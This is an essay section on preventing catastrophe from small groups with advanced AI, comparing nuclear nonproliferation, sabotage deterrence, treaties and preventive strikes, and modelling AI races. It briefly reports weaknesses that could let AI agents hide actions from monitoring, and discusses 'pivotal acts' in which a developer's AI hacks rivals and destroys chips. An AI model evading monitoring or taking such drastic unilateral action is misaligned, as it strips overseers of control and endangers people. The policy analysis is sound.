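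Inspections, alliances and the difficulty of making a bomb all helped keep countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. But the inspection system has failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Iraq joined and then ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors discovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War because they had been visiting the sites it declared. The IAEA has since gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites in countries that accept those powers. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm.

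AI chips are in one way easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium ore, but a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of those chips. The comparison is otherwise mostly discouraging:

- A bomb needs about as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago, whereas AI needs less compute for the same task every year.
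- Nobody can copy a kilogram of plutonium, but anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost.
- Nuclear plants are few and do recognisable work, while thousands of ordinary businesses use AI chips.
- The world survived the failures of nuclear control because a country that has a bomb can usually be deterred from using it. A sect that wants everyone dead cannot.

### Deterrence by sabotage

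Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals can restrain one another without a treaty. A state that tries to dominate the world with superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI, so they have a strong reason to stop it. They could start with espionage, escalate to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and finally bomb the data centres. Every government knows this, which should deter them all from trying.

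Hendrycks and colleagues call deterrence by sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Unlike a nuclear power, which threatens to retaliate after an attack and hopes never to do so, a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must know when that rival is close to success.

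It may be impossible to tell from outside how advanced a rival's AI project is. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but not a discovery that makes its chips ten times as useful. A nervous government might therefore attack an ordinary commercial project, while a complacent one might wait until its rival's AI could defend itself. Hendrycks and colleagues propose more transparency into data centres. This would help, but it requires some of the same cooperation as a treaty and would reveal little about new algorithms.

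Sabotage could also escalate. A government whose data centre has just been hit by a missile does not know whether more are coming. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack kills fewer people. Both measures seem worthwhile, though announcing its plans may also make it harder for a government to back down.

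There is some evidence that sabotage need not cause a large war. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly a joint American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so these cases are weak evidence of what would follow an attack on China or the United States.

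Carlsmith also objects that he considers the arrangement dangerously unstable, because it works only as long as countries can't protect their AI projects from sabotage. They have every reason to try, for instance by dispersing their chips or putting them underground, which would also make the chips harder for inspectors to find. A treaty could instead keep the projects vulnerable, so that deterrence supports the agreement rather than replacing it. Carlsmith suggests that members could deliberately build approved data centres where others could destroy them, and Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's chips.

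### Dominance by one state or coalition

If rivals cannot trust or deter one another, one of them might try to win. Carlsmith describes two proposals from 2024. Amodei's "entente" strategy called for a coalition of democracies to secure the chip supply, slow its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to achieve military superiority. The coalition would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, and would aim eventually to bring in the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

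A dominant coalition could inspect a suspicious site without its rivals' consent. It could also approve its own AI projects without showing its secret methods to an adversary's inspectors. Having to reveal those methods would be a serious obstacle under a treaty.

Getting there would be difficult because the coalition would first have to race ahead. Haste would make accidents more likely, and rivals would have all the reasons for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. The coalition's lead might also be too short. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States stopped. Kokotajlo reports that security staff at American AI companies assume Chinese intelligence has probably already penetrated them and could take what it really wanted. A country with a few months' lead would have to turn it into lasting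 control very quickly, perhaps through a single drastic act against every other developer.

Even if that worked, the result might be bad. Carlsmith worries about military dominance by any one country or coalition, including a democratic one, because nobody outside it could correct its mistakes or remove its leaders.

### Which route would stop a small group

All three routes are mainly designed for states, and they differ in how well they would restrain a private group.

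The treaty would do most to stop such a group from creating a new model. It would also prevent companies from publishing more capable open-weight models, which is how most groups would get a new model. But it would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that developers had trained with more compute than the draft allows, and they think it is infeasible to stop people from running the published ones. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. A group could legally run such a model on them without being inspected.

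Limits that work well against training work much less well against a hidden workforce of AI agents. A richer group could put 16 chips in each of ten buildings. The draft forbids owners from making such clusters work together, and slow connections between the buildings would make it hard to train a large model. But agents can divide up a project by exchanging short messages, so hardly anything would reveal the violation.

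Timing therefore matters a great deal. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no obvious sign that existing models could do much to bring superintelligence closer without further training, which made monitoring easier. They warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe without further training, governments would have to control how people use AI, which is more intrusive and may be impossible. A treaty signed late would still stop the problem from getting worse, but small groups would keep whatever they already had.

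Threats of sabotage are even less effective against a private group, which may have no known data centre to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and propose separate measures against terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips, help companies protect their models' parameters from theft, and encourage them to block malicious use. Rivals could cooperate on this even while threatening each other, since neither gains if terrorists can start a plague. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War for a similar reason.

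Threats could still work on governments that shelter a group, since those governments have plenty to lose even if the group does not. But a government that failed to notice the group cannot comply with such a threat, and may hide its failure if it expects punishment instead of help.

Dominance would in principle extend enforcement furthest, because the leading power could enter any country. It also protects least against a faction inside that power, which would take over both the strongest AI and the inspectors. The treaty is less vulnerable to this, but a faction that controlled the American or Chinese government could still veto inspections. Deterrence provides some protection without the faction's consent, because rivals spy on each other and can destroy each other's data centres. However, they would be watching for a bid for power and might easily overlook a laboratory.

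### The case for restraint, and its costs

Whether states would want any of this depends partly on whether holding back is in their interest. In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith argues that slowing or limiting AI development could be necessary for survival, because each new generation of AI may need more safety work than developers have time for. His main concern is loss of control, but he guesses that other dangers, such as biological weapons, strengthen the case for restraint.

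Carlsmith thinks it may be too pessimistic to assume, as people often do, that two countries in an AI race are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, there is a 50% chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too, since coming first lowers the risk and gives you more say over the future. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk.

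If a government values extinction at 0 and a world on its own terms at 100, rushing alone is worth 50 on average. Holding back together is worth more than that if the government values the resulting compromise between the two countries at more than about 56. Both countries can then be content to wait as long as each expects the other to wait. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by cooperating but might each run off after a hare. Trust and verification are more valuable in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side wants to cheat. Because each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other, a government that insists its rival is bound to race may cause the race.

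The weakness is that leaders have to believe in the danger. A leader who thinks his own project has only a 5% chance of causing extinction values rushing at 95% of victory, so he would wait only if the compromise were nearly as good as winning. Carlsmith credits the writer Holden Karnofsky with emphasising that such a leader may race whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement that stops everyone.

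Delay does harm even if everyone cooperates. People die each year whom advanced medicine might have saved, and humanity remains exposed to other catastrophes that safe superintelligence might prevent. Carlsmith assumes a yearly death rate of about 0.75% for individuals and a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. On those figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of losing control by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He expects that several years of safety research would easily meet this threshold, but that several decades might not.

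If existing AI lets more small groups build biological weapons, the yearly risk during a pause could be far higher than the 0.1% in this calculation. At 1% a year, each year of delay would need to reduce the risk of losing control by one percentage point to break even, assuming that superintelligence would remove the yearly risk. Carlsmith calls a rise in such background risks his biggest doubt about long delays in an ideally coordinated world. This risk is also a reason to start a pause early, before the dangerous capabilities are widespread, and to spend the time on defences.

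Carlsmith also admits several practical drawbacks. Restraint could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, and a democracy that slows down could fall behind an authoritarian rival. Adversaries would find it awkward to approve even safe projects. To get permission for its next model, an American company would have to show that the model was safe, which might mean revealing its methods to officials who could pass them to China, and any secret project would then advance faster. Carlsmith still favours serious efforts at restraint, preferably through safety standards that apply anew at each stage of development rather than one long pause.

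### What a cautious developer can do alone

Until states reach an agreement, much depends on individual companies. A company with a lead can use it for safety work, but only for as long as the lead lasts, which is little time if the lead is a few months. If the company leaves the race instead, less careful competitors will have the most capable models.

A cautious company that stays in the race can look for evidence that its own models are dangerous and show it to governments and competitors, who may then slow down too. It can publish methods that make AI safer without releasing its models' parameters or the techniques that make its models powerful. It can negotiate with competitors to avoid a race, if competition law allows it. It can also give defenders early access to capable models that it considers safe.

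Company promises can also become law gradually. First, a few leading developers agree on tests for dangerous capabilities and promise not to release a model that fails them. Newer companies then come under pressure to do the same. Eventually, governments make the tests compulsory and watch for projects abroad that avoid them. This process is slow, and in the meantime it gives no protection from a developer that never joins.

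The argument for staying in the race is also convenient for a company that already wants to stay in it. Each of its advances pushes competitors to go faster, and anyone who steals its best model gets a more capable one than they could have stolen from a slower company. A cautious developer with poor security may therefore add more to the risk from small groups than it removes.

### Diplomacy in 2026

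Scher and colleagues outline six stages leading up to and beyond a treaty. The first consists of joint declarations and limited information sharing. The second adds secure communication channels and confidential yearly disclosures. Binding limits start only in the third.

Governments were still near the start of this path in autumn 2026. In September Amodei called for the industry and governments to control the pace of AI development, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and leading American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The dialogue may build some trust, and the companies may keep their promises, but neither the dialogue nor the accord gives one country the right to inspect another's chips.

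Waiting makes an agreement harder to verify, because chips spread to more places and governments have more time to build secret data centres. Any government can already do some of the preparation without a treaty, by tracing where chips are and funding research on ways to verify their use. If that research takes two to five years, a government that might want a treaty by 2030 should already be funding it.

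## How attempts to stabilise the world can start conflicts

According to step 6 of the argument, building a strong prevention system can cause conflict. A system strong enough to stop groups anywhere from destroying the world would also give whoever ran it power over states, companies and ordinary citizens. Some of them might resist before the system was finished, even though nearly everyone would benefit from stopping such groups.

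### The commitment problem

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that states may still fail to settle if one side is about to become much stronger, because that side can't credibly promise to respect the settlement afterwards. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced this difficulty to large, rapid shifts in power.

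Suppose two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. Both value a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit today, so the stream of benefits is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If they fight, the winner takes the whole stream, and each side loses 1 from the war. A now has a 50% chance of winning. But B is about to gain control of a worldwide system for inspecting and shutting down AI, which will reduce A's chance to 20% from next year.

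Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to A. Next year it will be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so B will then have no reason to offer A more than 1 for all the years that follow. This year, B can offer at most the whole of this year's stake. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

to A, which does better by attacking now.

B also expects 4 from the war, so together they get 8 out of a possible 10. Each would get 5 if B could bind itself to share the stake equally for ever. B would gladly promise that today, but next year it could break the promise and A could do little about it. The war can therefore happen even though neither side is reckless or misinformed, and B may sincerely intend to be fair.

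An existing enforcer can also be in A's position. If a country it polices is about to get a weapon or an AI system that would make it immune to inspection, the enforcer may attack while it still can.

The result depends on how fast power shifts and how much damage a war would do. A would accept peace if its chance of winning next year were at least about 43%, or if the damage to each side were 4 or more. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, which is a good reason to doubt that the United States and China would deliberately start one over inspections. The temptation to attack is greater when the target seems unable to hit back or to find out who did it.

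The bargaining model behind *Replication Data for: Unfair fights* also suggests that preventive conflict is more likely when one side starts out much stronger than when the two are nearly equal, even if one is about to overtake the other. If so, forcing AI rules on small countries is more likely to start a war than rivalry between the two largest powers is, though a war between those two would be much worse.

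### The security dilemma

States can also frighten one another without any change in who enforces the rules. When a state does something to protect itself, its neighbours may feel less safe and arm in response, which leaves everyone worse off. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell whether others are preparing to attack or to defend.

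Preventive policing across borders could start conflicts because it requires the same abilities as a surprise attack on a rival. To stop a group abroad before it releases a weapon, a state would need to know where all the large clusters of chips are, get into foreign computer networks and reach any building within hours. The state could also use a complete register of data centres to choose targets, and could use a switch meant for a sect's chips to disable an army's.

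Iraq gave other governments a reason to worry that weapons inspectors might spy on them. It accused United Nations (UN) inspectors of spying throughout the 1990s, an accusation that was convenient for Iraq but partly true. In early 1999, weeks after the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for obstructing inspections, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications.

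Iran now makes a similar complaint. In November 2026 its deputy foreign minister said that a request to inspect bombed nuclear sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The complaint may be an excuse, but a careful inspection report would help an attacker plan the next raid.

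Inspection can also reveal weakness to a third country. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran learning how weak Iraq was than about American punishment for keeping inspectors out. A government might likewise hide a modest AI programme so that its neighbours think the programme is strong.

Some defences, such as air filters in schools, avoid the dilemma because they threaten nobody. But vaccinating a whole army against a rare disease could look like preparation for using that disease as a weapon, unless the government also offers the vaccine to its rivals.

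### Fear of the enforcer

A government that builds strong enforcement at home gains unusual power, and its citizens may doubt that it will use this power only against plotters. They may doubt it more if AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to support a coup, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe in *AI-Enabled Coups*. This is a commitment problem inside a country, because the government can promise restraint, but its citizens may have no way to hold it to that promise once the system works.

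Resistance usually starts when people stop cooperating. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Apple and Google made it much harder for anyone but a phone's owner to read its contents. In 2016 Apple fought a court order to help the FBI unlock a phone that a terrorist had used. Allies reacted too, and in 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, largely because of that surveillance.

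Enforcers can also damage the public services they use as cover. In 2011 the CIA ran a sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden. After this came out, militants killed polio vaccinators, whom they accused of spying, and some parents turned vaccinators away. Early detection of a pandemic depends on people being willing to give samples to health workers, so a similar scandal could weaken one of the best defences against biological weapons.

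The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues more generally that an AI system can serve its owner perfectly and still make society more dangerous, because other people will fight over what it is doing and whether it is fair. He wants such systems to be transparent and visibly fair, since "when things are more fair, people fight less".

Most people accept a lot of enforcement, including airport searches and tax audits, and those who object seldom take up arms. Fear of the enforcer therefore seems more likely to make people evade enforcement than to start a war. That fear becomes more dangerous if the government treats everyone who evades monitoring as a possible plotter, or if part of the army shares it.

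### Drastic action by a developer

A company could also start a conflict that no government wanted. Some people who worry about AI think the first developer of a powerful, obedient AI should carry out a pivotal act, a single drastic action that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. They reason that if other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an AI that kills everyone, so the developer should destroy its competitors' hardware while it can, for instance by melting the factories that make AI chips.

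In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch accepts the danger but argues that the developer doesn't have to do everything itself. It will probably have surprising new capabilities well before it has an AI able to disarm the world. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they can help bring in regulation.

He also argues that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. The developer might plan to hack into competitors' systems and erase their data, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, or threaten such attacks. People willing to join such a project will tend to distrust outsiders, and other institutions will not want to work with them. As employees leave, competitors will learn of the plan and fear for their property and perhaps their lives. That gives them a strong reason to race, since whoever finishes first can't be shut down. If the developer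 succeeds, its staff will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop them.

Critch thinks humanity should be able to disable computer hardware quickly in an emergency, for instance with devices that burn out electronics without an explosion. But he objects to AI developers planning and building these tools. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes that many people and institutions each do part of the job. This would be harder to coordinate, but no single actor would have to take such an extreme risk.

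Critics doubt that this slower process would be enough. One commenter on Critch's first post replied that people mostly favour pivotal acts because they expect the UN and similar bodies not to listen, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. A reply in *Pivotal acts means something specific* calls some objections to pivotal acts too general. Even if heroic deeds seldom change history, someone who relies on that rule will get no warning of an exception. Critch and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, disagree largely about whether anyone can name a set of politically acceptable steps that would work. By autumn 2026 governments had agreed to talk but not to any binding limits, so this question was still open.

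Even if the critics are right about institutions, a pivotal act depends on the developer being right that disaster is near and that its own AI is safe. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since the developer that most overestimates the safety of its AI may be the first to act. A company that could disarm the whole world would itself be a small group with enormous destructive power.

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd assumes that alignment succeeds, that AI systems follow their owners' orders, and that progress is fairly slow. To stabilise the world under these conditions, the first capable AI would have to hack into rival projects and then watch for new ones worldwide, because it could not build microscopic robots to melt chips. Herd warns that such a weak attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. He thinks a government would be more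 likely than a company both to try it and to set off a nuclear war.

Herd is just as worried about what happens if nobody tries to stabilise the world. More and more people would then control an AI that could improve itself in secret and attack the others. He thinks the first to attack would probably win, and that the most ruthless owner would be the least reluctant to do so. Another commenter objected that these fears conflict, because if a first strike wins so easily, a pivotal act should be easy too. Herd answered that a pivotal act can be possible and still very bloody, and that decent people may put it off until it would be even bloodier.

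That answer makes his scenario consistent, but not necessarily likely. Its likelihood depends largely on whether attackers would have such an advantage, which he mostly assumes. He hopes the first few owners of such AI will see the danger, declare a moratorium together, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely so that other governments accept the moratorium.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

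The best historical test of these fears is the use of force to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) describes a collection of every known attack on a nuclear facility since 1941 and every known case in which a state seriously considered one. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) reports more than a dozen attacks on the nuclear programmes of countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks happened during wars already under way, such as the Second World War and the Iran–Iraq War.

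By 2012 there had been only two peacetime strikes on nuclear reactors. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007, and neither attack led to a war. The raid on Osirak killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. After the 2007 strike, Syria bulldozed what was left of its reactor, and few foreign leaders condemned Israel.

Far more often, governments considered an attack and dropped the idea:

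- President Kennedy's options against China's programme in the early 1960s included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, his successor Lyndon Johnson was less pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, and military options came off the table.
- The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969 and later asked for American help to attack South Africa's.
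- India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks it would quite possibly have caused a war.
- In 1994 the United States was "prepared to risk a war" with North Korea, in the words of its defence secretary. It instead made a deal, the Agreed Framework, that halted the programme for some years.

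Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises a study of 219 cases. The chance of a peacetime preventive attack was about 6% when a country seemed to be less than four years from a bomb, compared with 1.9% in the comparison group. The commitment problem would predict this difference, since a shift in power was closer. But even when a bomb seemed that close, about 94% of cases passed without an attack, so something usually held governments back.

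It is less clear what held governments back from attacking nuclear programs. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that neither likely retaliation nor foreign condemnation deterred attackers, who would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. Yet Fuhrmann's own case histories include leaders who gave those reasons for holding back. Indian officials feared condemnation, and President George W. Bush expected "severe blowback" if he bombed Syria. Perhaps the prospect of retaliation or condemnation deters governments only when the threat seems moderate. If so, it would offer little protection against a government that believes a rival's AI could destroy it.

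The count also depends on what qualifies as an attack. In *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, Horschig includes cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, and finds 70 known operations between 1940 and 2023. Fifteen took place in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. The upward trend is slight, however, and her list includes Russian hacking of American nuclear laboratories, whose purpose is not publicly known. Israel was the suspected attacker in many of the other cases, so most states seem to avoid even covert force. Horschig also warned that such operations could turn the covert conflict between Israel and Iran into an open one, which soon happened.

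### Osirak and Iraq

A strike that doesn't start a war can still make the problem worse. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, doubts that Israel's raid delayed an Iraqi bomb much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Research published by Harvard's Belfer Center found that Iraq responded with a more determined weapons programme. According to this research, an attack can drive such work into secrecy while outsiders believe they have solved the problem, as with the secret programme that inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War.

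The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a much larger use of force to stop proliferation, at least as American leaders justified it. The war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 people. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme before the invasion, and the invaders found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Official inquiries in the United States and Britain concluded in 2004 that the intelligence had been unreliable.

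The commitment problem partly explains the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Iraq could not prove that it had no weapons, and American leaders did not believe it would stay disarmed once sanctions ended. But they also had other reasons for wanting Saddam Hussein gone. Fear of hidden weapons can be sincere and still serve as a pretext. Fear of a hidden AI programme would be an even more convenient pretext, since no search could prove that the programme did not exist.

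### Iran since 2025

The attacks on Iran have made it much harder to believe that a quick strike can stay limited, as the two peacetime raids had suggested. According to The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?*, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities and killing military leaders and nuclear scientists on the night of 12 June 2025, in an operation it called "preemptive". The United States joined the attack, dropping 14 bunker-buster bombs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, cites reports of a classified US assessment that the damage might delay an Iranian bomb by only a few months.

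That war ended after twelve days. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and started a much longer war. It had killed at least 8,000 people, according to The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks*. The United States and Iran were still attacking each other's forces in the Gulf in mid-November. Enforcement doesn't explain the whole conflict, because the countries had been enemies for decades and were fighting about more than Iran's nuclear programme. But preventing an Iranian bomb was a stated aim of both rounds of strikes.

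In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, because Iran had no history of open war with Israel. Their other prediction, that an attack would achieve little, has held up better. They reasoned that Iran had spread its facilities over many sites, might have others that nobody knew about, and had the experts to rebuild.

The strikes also left inspectors knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had agreed to let the IAEA visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but cancelled the visit when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. It had also lost track of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for up to ten bombs with further enrichment. Losing track of this material in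 a country at war is a very bad result for anyone trying to keep it from small groups.

Each side now wants the other to move first. Inspections were a key part of an interim agreement in June 2026, but Iran said it would allow them only after a final agreement, as AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran refuses to admit inspectors as long as the United States threatens further attacks, because inspections would reveal its secrets before it knew whether the threats would stop.

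An attack on an AI programme might go even worse than Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, a single reactor that Iraq could not easily replace. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips but not copies of the model stored elsewhere, and the survivors would have a strong reason to hide their next data centre.

### What lowers the danger

Gradual steps can prevent a war that a sudden change would cause. In the example of states A and B, suppose that A's chance of winning falls from 50% to 20% over four years instead of one, passing through 44%, 37% and 29%. B can keep the peace each year by giving A nearly all of that year's stake. B still gets 6 over the long run, compared with 4 from war. For AI, governments could start by registering chips, allow inspections later, and create powers to shut down data centres only after the inspections had worked for a while. IAEA head Rafael Grossi has proposed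 "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back to Iran, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). However, dangerous AI may arrive before the last step.

Compensation works if the side that gives it can't take it back. B could also prevent the war by handing over an extra 2.1 at the start, and both sides would be at least as well off as if they had fought. In practice, compensation has often been reversible. In 2015 Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and reimposed the sanctions, and Iran then expanded its programme. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korea has cited Libya as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. A country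 that forgoes its own advanced AI would therefore do better to ask for things it can keep, such as medicines and power stations, than for access to a foreign company's model.

Shared control of enforcement reduces the shift in power between governments. If inspectors need the consent of several governments to enter a country or disable its chips, no single government gains much power over the others. But each government's veto also slows enforcement, and there may be only hours to stop a group from releasing a pathogen. One compromise would be to let inspectors act immediately against private groups but require joint approval for any action against a state. This rule would be hard to apply to groups that a government protects or secretly controls.

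Mutual inspection makes the security dilemma less severe, because each side learns as much as it reveals. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Neither had to rely on the other's goodwill, and both could see that the inspectors were counting missiles rather than preparing an attack. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it.

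Limited mandates address the fear that an enforcer will use its powers for other purposes. A law can restrict inspectors to looking for particular kinds of work and forbid them to share what they find with the armed forces. After the reports of spying in Iraq, the UN replaced its inspection body with one whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments. The new inspectors went to Iraq in 2002. Their independence made their findings more credible, but they had no power to stop a government that had already decided to invade.

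## What conflict and enforcement do to alignment work

Step 7 of the argument is that conflict can harm alignment work. If so, enforcement meant to protect the world from small groups could, by causing conflict, make people more likely to lose control of AI. Enforcement could also make this less likely if it slows AI development and gives alignment researchers more time. Which effect is larger depends on how likely enforcement is to cause conflict and how much harm that conflict would do.

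### How conflict would harm alignment

Even a conflict without open war would leave less time for testing. In peacetime, a developer that finds a worrying flaw in a new model can hold it back for months. A government that expects its rival to use a similar model next week will be much less willing to wait. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design. Its scientists had enough uranium for only one and were confident, correctly, that it would work. Nobody can yet predict an AI's behaviour from theory as well as those scientists could predict the explosion.

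Secrecy would make outside checks harder. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A government at war would probably not let a nonprofit look for such weaknesses, let alone publish them. It could send its own inspectors, but fewer people would check their work, and other developers would not learn from their findings.

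The armed forces would also compete with alignment research for chips and for engineers, who can often make AI more capable as well as safer. They would still pay for some alignment research, because they want weapons that follow orders, but they would have less reason to pay for models that refuse harmful orders. So a conflict might advance alignment in the narrow sense of obedience while weakening the checks on whoever gives the orders.

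Rivals can cooperate on safety even when relations are bad. In 1962 an American defence official publicly described locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. But a state in a conflict would have more reason to keep alignment methods secret. The locks don't make a weapon more powerful, whereas alignment methods often make an AI more useful as well as safer, because it does what its developer intends.

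A war could also slow the development of dangerous AI. If fighting over Taiwan stopped the production of advanced chips, developers everywhere would have to rely on the chips they already had, perhaps for years. That would give alignment researchers more time, but governments would probably reserve many of those chips for the war, and researchers on opposite sides would stop sharing results. A delay that governments agree on would probably help alignment far more than an equally long delay caused by war.

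### A model of racing developers

Hostility can make developers careless even if no government tells them to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates the size of this effect in a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a random level of ability between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. A team doesn't care which team succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

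Suppose first that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has merely added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e × n).

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

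The table shows the risk of disaster when μ = 1. In that case, a team gains as much from dropping all its precautions as it could from the largest possible advantage in ability.

| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
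| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These figures follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts. In the model, more hostility always makes a disaster more likely. Adding teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take chances in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

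Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous. If every team knows every other team's ability, the leader can work out exactly how careful it can be and still win. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. The extra risk is not worth taking as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, where e is the hostility between teams and equals 1 at its maximum. The leader therefore chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. At full hostility, a lead of 0.5 means a 50% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 means a 90% risk.

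Conflict makes the race more dangerous in this model by raising e. Enforcement can make it safer by closing or merging projects, which lowers n. But inspections may also show rivals how close they are to each other, which could lead them to take more risks. Secrecy could avoid this, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make agreements harder to reach. Inspectors would reduce the problem if they could require precautions as well as report what they find.

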